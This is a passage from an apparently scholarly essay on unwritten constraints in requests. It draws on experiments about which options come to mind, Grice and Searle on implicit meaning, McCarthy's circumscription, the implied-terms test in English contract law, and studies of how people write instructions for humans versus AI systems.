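To test whether people decide this way, Morris and colleagues recruited 202 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. They excluded those who skipped a rating or gave every food the same one, which left 185. Participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and that their doctor had told them to avoid seeds, moist foods and anything that needed too much chewing. They had 30 seconds to decide what to cook themselves for dinner, then listed up to eight foods that had come to mind, including any they had rejected at once. Finally, they rated each food from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it in general, and again for how good it would be under the doctor's restrictions.

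The odd restrictions separate how much a person likes a food from how good a choice it is in the situation. On an ordinary evening, the foods a person likes are mostly good choices too, so a researcher could not tell which kind of value had brought them to mind. With the restrictions, the two ratings had a correlation of only 0.07. The table shows how many foods fell above and below the midpoint of each scale.

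| Foods and rating | Above midpoint | Below midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Foods that came to mind, general liking | 66% | 13% |
| Foods that came to mind, suitability tonight | 49% | 33% |
| Food finally chosen, suitability tonight | 85% | 3% |

A third of the foods people thought of were poor choices for someone with a sore mouth, but participants hardly ever picked one of these. Morris and colleagues confirmed the pattern with two regressions that estimated each rating's influence while holding the other constant. For the first, they sorted the foods into four kinds by whether a participant liked them and whether they suited the situation. If neither value mattered, each kind would make up 25% of the foods that came to mind. General liking raised a kind's share by 26 percentage points, and suitability raised it by 8.5.

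The second regression modeled the final choice. Morris and colleagues ranked each person's foods, and each step up in suitability multiplied the odds of choosing a food by about 27 (coefficient 3.3, 95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.1). The interval is wide, but even its lower end is a large effect. General liking had no reliable influence, and its estimated effect was slightly negative.

The regression on what came to mind has a weakness, because nobody knows which other foods a participant could have thought of. Morris and colleagues had to assume that a person's possible dinners include as many liked dishes as disliked ones. If people mostly know how to cook things they enjoy, even random recall would produce mostly dishes they like. Familiarity could also explain the result, so they tested 105 more people, who also rated how often they ate each food. General liking predicted what came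 to mind more strongly than frequency did (coefficients of 0.13 and 0.05).

A task with a known list of options avoids the guesswork. Morris and colleagues gave each month of the year a random value from 1 to 12 points, and participants learned these values over 132 choices between pairs of months. They then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. They knew that the points no longer mattered, but months with high points still came to mind more often. The effect was small. Among the 324 people in the first version, the odds of a 12-point month coming to mind were about 1.4 times those for a 1-point month. The effect appeared again in two replications, though it was only narrowly statistically significant in each.

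When Morris and colleagues pooled these experiments, they found that the worst months also came to mind somewhat more often than mediocre ones. This is evidence against a simple claim that bad options stay out of mind. Perhaps people most easily overlook unremarkable options, in which case something as extreme as a house fire might still occur to them. However, the participants had just spent over a hundred trials learning which months were worst. Few householders have had similar practice comparing ways to damage a home, so the finding may not apply to them.

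People also find it hard to search for bad options. In another experiment, with 387 people in the analysis, some named the meal they would most want someone to cook for them and others named the meal they would least want. Liked foods came to mind during the search for a bad meal over six times as often as disliked foods did during the search for a good one. This comparison again assumes that people know about as many bad meals as good ones. A version with months, which had equal numbers of good and bad options, found a difference in the same direction, but the difference was significant in only one of its two batches of data.

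All these experiments rely on people remembering what they were thinking moments earlier. Morris and colleagues chose this method because asking people to think aloud might change what they think of. In a pilot with 599 people, participants reported considering 3.7 meals on average, and about a third of a meal more for every ten extra seconds of thinking time. It makes sense that people reported more meals when they had more time, but this does not show that the reports are complete, because people might not remember an idea they dismissed in half a second.

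Phillips, Morris and Cushman had avoided this problem by working backwards from choices. Their participants learned point values for 14 common nouns and then answered questions to which the points were again irrelevant, such as which noun contains the most vertical lines. In the analysis of 205 people, the best-fitting model was one in which past value influenced which words entered the set. The researchers counted only words that the participant could later recall, so forgetting does not explain the result. But past value had just 17% of the weight on average, and it had almost no influence on about half of the participants. The rest of the weight was on the words' value for the current question, probably because people had a rough cue to it, such as a word's length.

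Cached value is therefore one of several influences. Morris and colleagues point out that people can sometimes search memory directly for what the situation needs, such as a food that isn't chewy. Tracey Mills and Jonathan Phillips found that the members of a category that come to mind are those with high values on the features relevant to that category, according to *Latest Works*, a list of papers from Phillips's laboratory at Dartmouth, PhilLab. If so, what comes to mind depends heavily on the category a person is thinking about. Someone thinking about "ways to mount a candle" would produce a very different list from someone thinking about "fire hazards in this room", even if both had the same memories.

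### Immoral acts that people call impossible

Stealing lunch from the communal refrigerator would be quick, free and close at hand, but Sally probably doesn't weigh it against the restaurants. Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, tested whether people rule out such acts before giving them any thought. Their participants read short stories about someone with a problem and judged whether various actions were possible. In one story, a man's car breaks down on the way to the airport. The 144 actions were of five kinds:

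- ordinary, such as hailing a taxi
- improbable, such as fixing the car by banging on it
- physically impossible, such as teleporting to the airport
- immoral, such as sneaking onto public transport
- irrational, such as selling the car in return for a ride

Half of the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the others answered only after that time had passed. Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) reports that people with time to reflect called a quarter of the immoral actions impossible, while people in a hurry called as many as half impossible. *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* (Phillips, 2017) gives a figure of almost 40% for hurried answers, but that figure combines immoral and irrational actions. In a separate blog post, Phillips (2017) adds that the effect was weaker for irrational actions. Time pressure made no real difference to judgements about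 ordinary actions.

Everyone in the study presumably knew that people dodge fares. Phillips and Cushman infer that people have a quick, default sense of what is possible that leaves out many immoral actions, and a slower one that follows the laws of physics. Phillips regards the default as a useful shortcut because immoral actions seldom solve people's problems. Cushman suggested to the *Harvard Gazette* that it may also help people behave well, because an act can start to look tempting once someone admits it is possible.

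However, the experimenters named each act for these participants, and calling a named act impossible is different from failing to think of it. In the experiment with the 14 nouns, some participants also had to judge quickly whether each noun had been a "possible" choice in the first part of the study. They tended to call low-scoring words impossible, although nothing about those words was immoral. This tendency disappeared after a delay. Low value thus seems to make an option both less likely to come to mind and more likely to seem impossible, but the experiment did not show that one effect causes the other.

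The answer format is a further difficulty, because a participant with 1.5 seconds and a choice between two answers cannot reply "possible, but he shouldn't". *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility* (Acierno, Mischel and Phillips, 2022) reports a larger study with 240 actions in 12 stories, again with yes-or-no answers. In one story, a mother discovers that the cake she has baked for her son's class contains nuts, and one child is allergic. Participants judged whether actions such as lying about the cake were possible, or answered one of five moral questions about them, such as whether the action was acceptable or someone should do it.

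For immoral actions, the average correlation between answers to the different moral questions was 0.83 when people hurried and 0.23 when they took their time. People who hurried also judged improbable, irrational and physically impossible actions to be impermissible more often. Acierno, Mischel and Phillips take this as evidence that quick moral judgements draw on a default sense of what is possible. But the results would be the same if hurried people simply pressed "yes" or "no" according to whether they reacted well or badly to each action. If so, people in the first study may often have answered "impossible" as a quick way of objecting.

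Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the basic effect in a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews a study's plan before the researchers collect the data. The effect varied with how immoral the act was, for example between killing a person and torturing a child. They also set the stories in a war, where killing enemy combatants is permissible but killing civilians is not. This did not shift people's judgements as they had expected. Perhaps the default, like a cached value, reflects what is usually wrong and adjusts poorly to the particular case. Another possible explanation is that people who have never fought have no quick sense of the rules of war.

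Even without time pressure, young children deny that immoral acts are possible, but they may misunderstand the question. "Could someone steal?" can mean "Is anyone able to steal?" or "Is stealing allowed?" Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman (2025) tried to remove this ambiguity in *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*. They asked 159 children aged four to seven about 12 events, including cheating in a game and ripping someone else's drawing on purpose. They asked some children whether someone "could" do these things and others whether someone "has ever" done them, which is not a question about permission.

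The wording made no significant difference for the immoral events. Four-year-olds mostly said that such things could not happen and never had, while children older than about six and a quarter mostly accepted both. In a second experiment, 61 children aged five to seven judged whether somebody's claim to have done one of these things could be true. They said yes about half the time for the immoral acts. Pabla and colleagues conclude that researchers can take children's denials at face value, which supports the idea that children's early sense of what is possible excludes what is wrong.

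The conclusion is still surprising, since children of this age cheat and hit one another. Pabla and colleagues suggest that a question about people in general may not prompt children to consult their own memories. They also accept that the children could have misunderstood all three questions in some other way. A child who says "no" to anything naughty would give the same answers. Ambiguity could still explain the adults' answers. Pabla and colleagues note that even adults who are asked to deliberate call immoral acts impossible more than 25% of the time, probably because some of them think the question is about what is permissible.

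The children were even more likely to call an event impossible when it was improbable, such as someone owning a pet peacock, than when it was immoral. Strangeness alone can therefore make an event seem impossible. In *How we know what not to think*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) review research from across the cognitive sciences and conclude that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable. They propose that this bias exists mainly because it helps people make decisions, and that it carries over into other kinds of thinking, such as moral judgement and reasoning about causes.

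Fixing the candle under a curtain is neither likely nor valuable, so on this account few householders would think of it. Using the tack box as a shelf is valuable but unusual, and many people miss that too. The evidence for the account is strongest for ordinary choices such as dinner. It is weaker for serious harms, because the studies that measured what came to mind used foods, months and nouns, and the studies that used immoral acts gave participants the acts instead of asking them to think of some.

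### The chance of thinking of a rare option

If options come to mind by something like a random draw, the chance of thinking of a particular one is easy to calculate. Let p be the probability that a single draw produces the option, and n the number of independent draws. The probability that it comes up at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a harmful option has p = 0.001 and a person makes 20 draws, the chance of drawing it at least once is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. The person would need 693 draws for an even chance. The table gives the chance for other values.

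| Probability per draw | 4 draws | 20 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.9% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.0001 | 0.04% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The column for four draws is the most realistic, since people in the dinner pilot reported 3.7 meals on average. The probabilities in the left-hand column are illustrative, and the true figure for a given harm would depend on the person and the task. For example, a parent whose child once pulled down a curtain will think of curtains sooner than most people.

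The problem is worse because a task usually allows many different harms. Suppose that 100 harmful actions each have a probability of 0.001 per draw. Someone who makes 20 draws will think of about two of them on average and miss the other 98. Thinking of those two may well make the person feel that they have considered the dangers.

Independent draws are a simplification because they allow the same idea to come up repeatedly. In the model of Morris and colleagues, the k candidates are all different. This can change the answer a good deal, because once the usual options have been named, each further option is much more likely to be unusual. Imagine three usual options with a probability of 0.3 each and 100 unusual ones with 0.001 each. A person who must list 20 different options will almost certainly name the three usual ones and 17 unusual ones, so any particular unusual option has about a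 17% chance of appearing. With a list of four, the chance is only about 1%.

Few people get that far, however, because they stop when they have something good enough. The model fixes k in advance, but Nelle and Cushman (2022), in *Evidence for Dynamic Consideration Set Construction in Open-Ended Problems*, argue that people decide as they go whether to look for another option. In the simplest case, with one option left to examine, a person whose best option so far is worth b should continue only if

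E[max(b, V)] > b + c,

where V is the unknown value of the remaining option, c is the cost of evaluating it and E stands for the expected value. Suppose the best option so far is worth 8, and the next is equally likely to be worth 4 or 10. The person can always fall back on the 8, so continuing leads to 8 or 10, an average of 9. Looking further is worthwhile if it costs less than 1.

A person who follows such a rule will tend to stop just after finding a good option, so the last option considered should be better than the earlier ones. If people instead settled on a fixed number of options, the last should be worse, because the most promising ideas come first. Nelle and Cushman tested this with data from the months task, in which participants had listed the months in the order they considered them. People were more likely to stop after a month with a later third letter. Each step along the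 alphabet raised the rate of stopping by about 7%, so a letter ten places later nearly doubled it. A second experiment, with a memorised list of 13 unrelated nouns, showed the same tendency.

Calendar order, as well as value, affected which months came to mind. About 31% of participants thought of January before any other month, compared with the 8% expected by chance, and 14% went through the months strictly in calendar order. Nelle and Cushman left this last group out of their main analysis, but including it did not change the result.

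If people stop at the first good answer, they search least when a task is easy. Someone who immediately thinks of using a wall bracket to fix a candle to a wall may never consider a second option, while someone who is stuck may run through a dozen ideas, some of them dangerous.

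## What goes without saying in language, logic and contracts

The householder who settles on a wall bracket never mentions curtains. Perhaps curtains didn't come to mind, but people also leave things out because their listeners can fill them in, and that could explain the omission instead.

### Saying no more than necessary

The philosopher Paul Grice gave this explanation its standard form in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He observes that conversation is usually a joint activity, in which people expect each other to contribute what its purpose requires at that stage. He calls this expectation the Cooperative Principle and divides it into more specific maxims. The maxims of quantity are to give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. The maxim of relation is to be relevant.

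In one of Grice's examples, a driver standing by a stationary car says that they are out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage might at least be open and have petrol to sell, so the driver can infer this without being told. Grice calls an unstated message of this kind a *conversational implicature*.

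Grice worded the maxims for exchanging information, but he thought they should also cover directing other people's actions, and he found parallels outside conversation. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects an assistant to hand over four, not two or six. A helper asked to place a candle can reason the same way. The householder presumably wants to keep living in the room, so they can't have meant the candle to go where it would set the room on fire.

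Grice was less sure about the maxim against saying too much, since extra information might only waste time. But he noted that listeners may look for a point in it and be misled. In his opening example, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. Because the last remark is true of nearly everyone who works in a bank, mentioning it suggests that this friend is dishonest or that his colleagues are treacherous. Similarly, a householder who says "please don't burn my passports" will make the helper wonder what prompted the request. Stating an obvious limit can also make the unlisted ones look optional. The judge in Sanford's case took his very thorough contract as a sign that he would accept a leaking roof.

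Grice's definition is too narrow to cover every unwritten constraint. For something to be a conversational implicature, the speaker must think that the listener can work it out, and a householder who has never thought about curtains has no such expectation about them. The householder may well expect the helper to be sensible, which includes keeping flames away from fabric, but the helper then has to discover what that general expectation covers. Grice also accepted that implicatures are often indeterminate, because several different assumptions could make the same remark cooperative. This does no harm in his garage example, but it is more of a problem for a helper who must decide how many centimetres from the curtain is enough.

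For a time, Grice thought that the maxims rested on something like a contract. In his example, a stranger joins a driver in tinkering under the hood. They now share the aim of mending the car, even if each wants it mended in order to drive off and leave the other stranded. Grice gave up the idea because it doesn't fit quarrels and letters comfortably. But it fits requests for help rather well, and the example shows how little two people need to have in common beyond the immediate task.

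### Literal meaning and its background

Grice distinguished what a speaker says from what the speaker implies. John Searle, another philosopher of language, argued that even literal meaning depends on unstated assumptions. *The Limits of Expressibility* (Recanati, 2002) quotes Searle's example of a restaurant customer who orders a steak with fried potatoes. The customer takes it for granted that the waiter won't deliver the meal to the customer's house, encase the steak in concrete or stuff it into the customer's pockets. The order contains no hint or irony, yet a waiter who served the steak in concrete would not have fulfilled it.

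Recanati identifies three properties of such assumptions. Every utterance depends on an indefinite number of them. They can also change with the setting, and what counts as obeying changes with them. Stabbing a lawn with a knife doesn't normally count as obeying an order to cut the grass, but it might at a firm that sells turf in strips. Finally, nobody can write the assumptions down without relying on further ones to interpret the new words. If the customer adds "and not encased in anything", the waiter still has to know that sauce doesn't count as encasing.

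The linguist and philosopher Jerrold Katz held instead that a speaker could always, in principle, replace an utterance with a fully explicit sentence. On his view, people use context mainly to avoid "wasteful verbosity". Searle had once defended a similar principle, that whatever can be meant can be said, and later denied that his examples threatened it. Recanati argues that the examples are incompatible with the principle on its most natural reading.

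For task descriptions, the disagreement is about whether a complete K exists. If Katz is right, it does, and authors leave it unwritten because writing it out would take too long. If Recanati is right about the examples, every list of limits is incomplete, and an author always depends on a solver who shares the relevant practices. The examples are imagined cases rather than experiments, and they don't rule out that a finite list is good enough for a narrow task with familiar tools.

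Searle's steak example also raises a difficulty for the notation. If serving the steak encased in concrete does not obey the order, the action falls outside A(K), the set of actions that satisfy everything stated, and is an ordinary failure. If the order is read more literally, the waiter has brought a steak with fried potatoes, so the action satisfies K and falls in the dangerous gap. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on how much background a reader brings to K. The acceptable set E does not change, because the customer would send the dish back on either reading.

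### What "can" and "must" leave out

Some words depend more openly on unstated limits. *Modals*, such as "can", "must" and "have to", express what is possible or necessary. People say that particles can't go faster than light, that you can't keep treating her that way, and that you can't complete a career in research without a few mistakes. The first "can't" is about physical law, the second about morality and the third about probability. Many other languages also use one word for all three.

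The linguist Angelika Kratzer explained this by giving each modal a single meaning that applies to a restricted set of possibilities, which Phillips and Knobe (2018), in *The psychological representation of modality*, call the domain. Let w be the actual situation, and let f be a function that picks out the possibilities that matter in it, written f(w). Then, for any statement φ:

- "It must be that φ" is true in w if and only if φ is true in every possibility v in f(w).
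- "It can be that φ" is true in w if and only if φ is true in at least one possibility v in f(w).

"Have to" works like "must". Phillips and Knobe illustrate the effect of the domain with the claim that students have to study for the final exam if they want an A. A student could also get an A by reading the teacher's mind, cheating, or guessing every answer correctly, and the claim is true only because people ignore these possibilities. If the domain contained everything that is physically possible, it would include cheating and lucky guesses, and the claim would be false.

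Permissions work the same way. A householder who tells a helper "you can use anything in the kitchen" has in mind a domain of uses that excludes burning the cookbooks for fuel. A helper with a wider domain will read the sentence as permitting things the householder never meant to allow.

Kratzer's fuller version ranks the possibilities, and "must" then concerns only those in f(w) that no other possibility in f(w) outranks. With this ranking, a limit can be set aside when nobody can keep it. On an ordinary evening, the possibilities in which a locked-out tenant finds a key outrank those in which someone breaks the door, so it is false that anyone must break it. If a person is trapped inside and no key is within reach, every possibility in which they get out may include a broken door. Linguists dispute parts of the theory and debate whether modals would be better understood in terms of scales.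 Phillips and Knobe reply that their proposal needs only the parts that even the critics accept.

Phillips and Knobe propose that people restrict possibilities in the same way when they think, even without using words. Physical law, probability and morality together determine which possibilities people consider, as do goals, conventions and other considerations. In their example, another driver's car breaks down on the way to the airport. She could hail a taxi, call a friend, steal a car, persuade the airport to delay the flight, or levitate. Phillips and Knobe suggest that she may treat only the taxi and the friend as real possibilities. Stealing a car is immoral, getting the flight delayed is improbable and levitating is physically impossible, but she represents all three alike, as not worth considering. They also make the bolder claim that people blend these considerations by default,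 even when only one is relevant, and that it takes effort to think about physical possibility alone.

Part of their evidence comes from judgements about causes. In one story, a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. A professor and an assistant each take one, and the receptionist then has no pen for an important message. Either of them could have prevented the problem, yet participants said that only the professor caused it. Phillips and Knobe suggest this is because people judge causes by imagining how things could have gone differently. The domain of possibilities they consider includes the professor following the rules, but they have no particular reason to imagine the assistant leaving an allowed pen alone.

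In another study, people still chose the professor even though the professor always took pens and the assistants never did. Morality therefore seems to have an effect of its own, beyond any belief that professors seldom take pens. But the answers could reflect blame if some participants heard "Who caused the problem?" as "Whose fault was it?"

Phillips and Knobe argue that one shared representation explains such effects better than several separate mechanisms that happen to agree. Their appeal to simplicity is reasonable, and the experiments on hurried judgements of possibility fit it. But an option can come to mind and still be outside the domain. The stranded driver, for example, may notice a car with the keys in it and immediately dismiss the idea of taking it.

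If the proposal is right, it explains how people can agree on a limit without discussing it. When a passenger asks a friend for a way to the airport and theft is in neither person's domain, the passenger doesn't need to rule it out. This works only if their domains match. A small child's domain may differ, and so may a machine's, although how well language models infer such limits has to be tested by experiment.

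### The bridge that nobody mentioned

Computer scientists ran into the same omissions when they tried to write common sense in logic. A person can use a rowboat to cross a river if it has oars and rowlocks, if these are unbroken and fit each other, and so on. However long the list becomes, somebody will think of another condition. McCarthy (1980), in *Circumscription*, calls this the *qualification problem*.

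He illustrates it with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals come to a river, where there is a rowboat that seats two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they will eat the missionaries. How can everyone cross? The computer scientist Saul Amarel had described each stage by the number of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so the group begins at 331 and can reach 000 in eleven crossings.

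McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but he points out that it doesn't rule one out either. When the puzzle is changed to exclude bridges, he proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. Told the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy calls him an inventive dunce. Amarel's three numbers cannot represent any of his ideas, but neither the wording of the puzzle nor ordinary facts about boats logically entail that three numbers are enough.

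*Circumscription* is McCarthy's method for reaching the normal reading without listing every exclusion. It is a rule for conjecturing that the only things with some property are those that must have it, given the facts. He demonstrates it with toy blocks, and the same steps work for the river. Let Way(x) mean that x is a way across, and suppose that the only relevant fact is Way(boat). Circumscribing Way gives the following formula, in which Φ can be any property:

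[Φ(boat) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → Way(x))] → ∀x(Way(x) → Φ(x)).

In words, if the boat has a property Φ, and everything with Φ is a way across, then every way across has Φ. A four-step proof then shows that the bridge is not a way across.

1. Let Φ(x) be "x is the boat".
2. The boat is the boat, so it has Φ.
3. Anything that is the boat is a way across, because Way(boat) is a fact.
4. Therefore every way across is the boat, and since a bridge is not the boat, no bridge is a way across.

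Now suppose the puzzle's author adds that there is a usable bridge a mile upstream. The facts become Way(boat) and Way(bridge), so the formula requires a Φ that is true of both. "x is the boat" no longer qualifies, and the conclusion that there is no other way across no longer follows. Logicians call reasoning *non-monotonic* if adding a premise can remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic.

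The possible leak calls for a different rule, that a boat can cross a river unless something is wrong with it. McCarthy (1986), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, based most of his examples on this idea of assuming as little abnormality as the facts allow. A program might have these rules:

- A boat that is not abnormal can cross.
- A boat with a leak is abnormal.
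- A boat without oars is abnormal.

Circumscribing "abnormal" yields the conjecture that only a leak or missing oars can be wrong with a boat. If the facts mention neither, a further circumscription yields the conjecture that the boat has neither problem, so the program concludes that the boat can cross.

But suppose the program's database includes the fact that a chain fastens the boat to a post. The program still reaches the same conclusion, because no rule connects chains with abnormality and circumscription can't supply an abnormality that is missing from the list. McCarthy states that the result depends on having taken all the relevant facts into account, and he suggests that a cautious program could look for more facts before carrying out its plan.

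A program that judged requests in this way would accept any action unless something about it was listed as abnormal, such as causing a fire or breaking furniture. If the list didn't cover identity documents, the program would accept tacking up an open passport to catch the wax. The assumption that lets a program ignore unmentioned bridges also makes it ignore unlisted harms. The opposite default, rejecting any action that no rule permits, would protect the passport but also rule out using the tack box as a shelf.

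In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, using a bridge to cross the river is cheating, because by convention a puzzle contains only the objects that its text and common knowledge require. McCarthy remarks that if six real travellers had this problem, one would treat the absence of a bridge only as a hypothesis. "No bridges" is thus an unwritten constraint for the person who sets the puzzle, but a mistaken limit for real travellers, who would welcome a bridge.

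Some of McCarthy's critics thought a program could give the bridge a low probability. He replied that people arrive at the normal interpretation before they consider bridges or sea monsters, so they have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. He offered no measurements to support this observation about human thought, but it agrees with the evidence that people consider only a few options.

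### The officious bystander

When parties dispute something their contract doesn't mention, English courts will sometimes *imply a term*, which means treating the contract as if it contained a clause that nobody wrote. In *Reigate v Union Manufacturing Co (Ramsbottom) Ltd* (1918), Lord Justice Scrutton required the term to be necessary for the contract to work as a business arrangement. He also required that both parties, if asked about it during the negotiations, would have said it was too clear to be worth stating.

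The best-known version of the test comes from *Shirlaw v Southern Foundries (1926) Ltd* (1926 is part of the company's name). According to the report of the Court of Appeal (1939), Southern Foundries appointed Alan Shirlaw managing director for ten years from December 1933. Under the company's rules, anyone who stopped being a director also stopped being managing director. Federated Foundries then acquired Southern's shares, and new rules gave it the power to remove Southern's directors, which it used to remove Shirlaw in March 1937. Nothing in his contract expressly forbade this, but the judges decided by two to one that the contract contained an implied term forbidding it, and he kept his £12,000 in damages.

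Lord Justice MacKinnon, in the majority, imagined an officious bystander who interrupts the negotiations to suggest writing down an unstated term. If the term goes without saying, the parties "would testily suppress him with a common 'Oh, of course!'" This test is close to the definition of an unwritten constraint, and neither requires anyone to have thought of the violation beforehand.

Suppose a householder asks someone to fix the candle to the wall, and a bystander says, "Shouldn't you mention that it mustn't go under the curtain?" The householder snaps, "Oh, of course!" The limit clearly passes the test, whether or not the householder had already thought about curtains. But the bystander had to think of curtains in order to ask, and most requests are made with no bystander present.

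The test is less decisive about the wall, because the answer depends on how the question is worded. The householder says "of course" when asked whether the helper should avoid damaging the wall, but hesitates when asked whether the helper should avoid making holes in it, because a bracket needs screws. Both questions concern the same two screws. In *Marks and Spencer Plc v BNP Paribas Securities Services Trust Company (Jersey)* (2015), a dispute over whether a tenant who ended a lease early could recover rent paid in advance, Lord Neuberger of the UK Supreme Court repeated a warning to formulate the bystander's question "with the utmost care".

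Hesitation can also mean that the author has no settled limit. The householder might accept no holes, holes no wider than a screw, or any hole that filler can hide. In 1973 the House of Lords refused to imply a term to fill a gap of this kind in a building contract, because at least four different terms could have filled it. A helper in this position knows there is probably a limit but not what it is, and would do best to ask.

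*Marks and Spencer* also shows where the legal test differs from the definition of an unwritten constraint. Lord Neuberger held that a judge should consider how reasonable people in the parties' position would answer, not how the actual parties would. He added that a judge should not add a term to a detailed commercial contract just because the parties would have agreed to it. An unwritten constraint depends on the actual author's answer, even if it is eccentric. A householder who treasures a cardboard tack box has a real limit on how it may be used, although no reasonable stranger would guess it.

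He also treated implying a term as a separate process from interpreting the contract. McCunn (2016), in *Belize It or Not*, criticises this as a backward step. Searle's restaurant example gives that criticism some support. If unstated practices help settle what words literally mean, a judge who relies on them may sometimes be interpreting the contract rather than adding to it.

Finally, suppose a couple make the request together, and the only good place for the candle is behind a framed photograph. The bystander asks whether the helper should leave the photograph where it is. One partner says "of course" and the other says nobody would mind moving it. MacKinnon's test requires a common answer, so it implies no term here. The judges in *Shirlaw* disagreed in much the same way. Sir Wilfrid Greene, who dissented, thought the contract assumed, but did not guarantee, that Shirlaw would remain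 a director. He compared it to a club that appoints a president for a fixed period, which assumes he will stay a member but does not ensure it. Greene added that, for all anyone could tell, the parties had discussed the matter without agreeing, or had deliberately avoided a controversial subject.

Let E₁ and E₂ be the sets of actions that the first and second partner would accept. Under MacKinnon's test, a limit binds only if both partners affirm it, so the helper may do anything in E₁ ∪ E₂, the actions that at least one partner accepts. A cautious helper would keep to E₁ ∩ E₂, the actions that both accept, and leave the photograph alone. Courts have a good reason for the looser standard, since an implied term can make someone pay thousands of pounds for breaking a promise they never wrote down. By being cautious, the helper risks only a less convenient place for the candle or the trouble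 of asking the couple to decide.

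## The argument from unconsidered options to unwritten constraints

The couple can disagree about the photograph because a bystander has mentioned it. Most unwritten constraints never come up at all, and the research on functional fixedness and on what comes to mind suggests an argument about which ones these are:

1. People mostly forbid actions that they imagine someone taking.
2. Value, habit and the usual function of objects filter what people imagine.
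3. The limits people omit therefore cluster where a violation would be bad, odd or contrary to an object's usual use.
4. A solver without the same filter can reach those violations.

If all four premises hold, the dangerous gap A(K) \ E is systematic. Many authors would fail to forbid the same kinds of action for the same reasons, and a solver that searches differently would find those actions.

Counting how many requests omit a limit cannot establish the argument. Let m be the probability that an author thinks of a violation, and s the probability that an author who has thought of it writes a limit against it. A request then contains the limit with probability m × s. Suppose that 1% of householders who ask for a candle on the wall write "don't start a fire". Perhaps 2% think of fire and half of those mention it (0.02 × 0.5), or perhaps half think of fire and 2% of those mention it (0.5 ×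 0.02). The argument requires m to be low, but a low s can produce the same omission rate.

### What people bother to forbid

Written instructions contain few prohibitions. *Learning Micro-Planning Rules for Preventative Expressions* describes a collection of instructional texts in which phrases such as "don't", "never" and "take care" occurred 1,283 times, making up 2.7% of all expressions. The true share of prohibitions is lower, because the count includes sentences that prohibit nothing, such as those about what to do if you don't like a file's colours. Yet Vander Linden points out in *A Corpus Study of Negative Imperatives in Natural Language Instructions* that most of the actions open to someone following instructions are wrong for the situation, so writers warn against only a tiny share of the possible mistakes.

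The way people use negatives gives some support, though not much, to the premise that people forbid what they imagine someone doing. *Are asymmetries in imperative negation based in usage?* (2025), a comparison of commands across the world's languages, draws on the idea that a negative sentence presupposes something about the conversation, usually that its positive counterpart is already under consideration. "Don't feed the dog" sounds natural to a guest holding a biscuit, but puzzling to someone who has come to read the gas meter. The support is limited because a writer can copy a warning from an older manual without imagining anyone doing what it forbids.

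A more serious difficulty is that people also leave out things they have seen. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 people demonstrations of 15 tasks, such as sorting objects into bins, and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person. Instructions were about 9 words long for tasks with one movement and about 16 for tasks with three or more. Each movement involves an action, an object and a destination. As tasks grew, the share of these components that people mentioned in any form fell from 95% to 74%, and the number of separate movements they described fell from 100% to 21% of the true number. They wrote the equivalent of "put the yellow things in the left bin" instead of listing the mug, the bowl and the plate.

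Everyone in the study had just watched the whole task, so a failure of imagination cannot explain what they left out; they were saving effort. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (2024) applies the same idea to AI assistants, with a method that assumes people weigh how informative an instruction is against the effort of communicating it. However, Xu and Wu counted missing parts of the task, not missing limits, and a person may leave out parts to save effort but leave out limits because they never thought of them.

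An author can also economise by leaving out a limit without deciding to, so the division into thinking of a limit and then mentioning it is too neat. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein considers a builder who calls "Bring me a slab" in contrast with other sentences, such as "Bring two slabs", that need not have crossed the builder's mind. Likewise, a householder who gives instructions without thinking of fire can still be economising, because they would mention it at once to a helper who seemed not to understand flames. Wittgenstein also remarks that whether a definition needs a clarifying word depends partly on the person who hears it. The test is therefore what the author would write for a reader who lacked common sense. An author who was economising would add the limit for that reader, while one who could not think of the violation would still leave it out.

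Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, varied the reader by asking 16 professionals to describe a project lasting several months twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI system, with 20 minutes for each. The AI versions averaged 346 words and the colleague versions 175. Participants expected an AI to follow the letter of an instruction. One worried that an AI told to "use a database" would pick a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would know to choose something simple. People evidently omit things because they trust the reader. Participants also felt that they needed to be sparing with a colleague's attention but not with an AI's, so they had less reason to keep the AI version short.

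The extra words were mainly of three kinds. All 16 participants spelled out the outputs they wanted, half listed sources of information, and many set points where the AI had to stop and check in. None of these is a list of forbidden actions. Perhaps the participants could not think of any more limits, but many of their projects were literature reviews and software designs, which carry less risk of disaster than a task involving an open flame. Check-ins also make sense for someone who cannot foresee what will go wrong, because that person can then reject an action they never imagined.

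An experiment could separate economy from blindness by varying both the reader and what the author has in mind. Half of the participants would write the candle request for an experienced assistant, and half for a robot with no common sense. Half of each group would first proofread a news story about a curtain fire as a supposedly unrelated task. The table shows how often each explanation predicts that people will mention curtains.

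| Reader | Fire story beforehand | If people are economising | If they fail to imagine the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | no | rarely | rarely |
| Assistant | yes | rarely | more often |
| Robot | no | often | rarely |
| Robot | yes | often | often |

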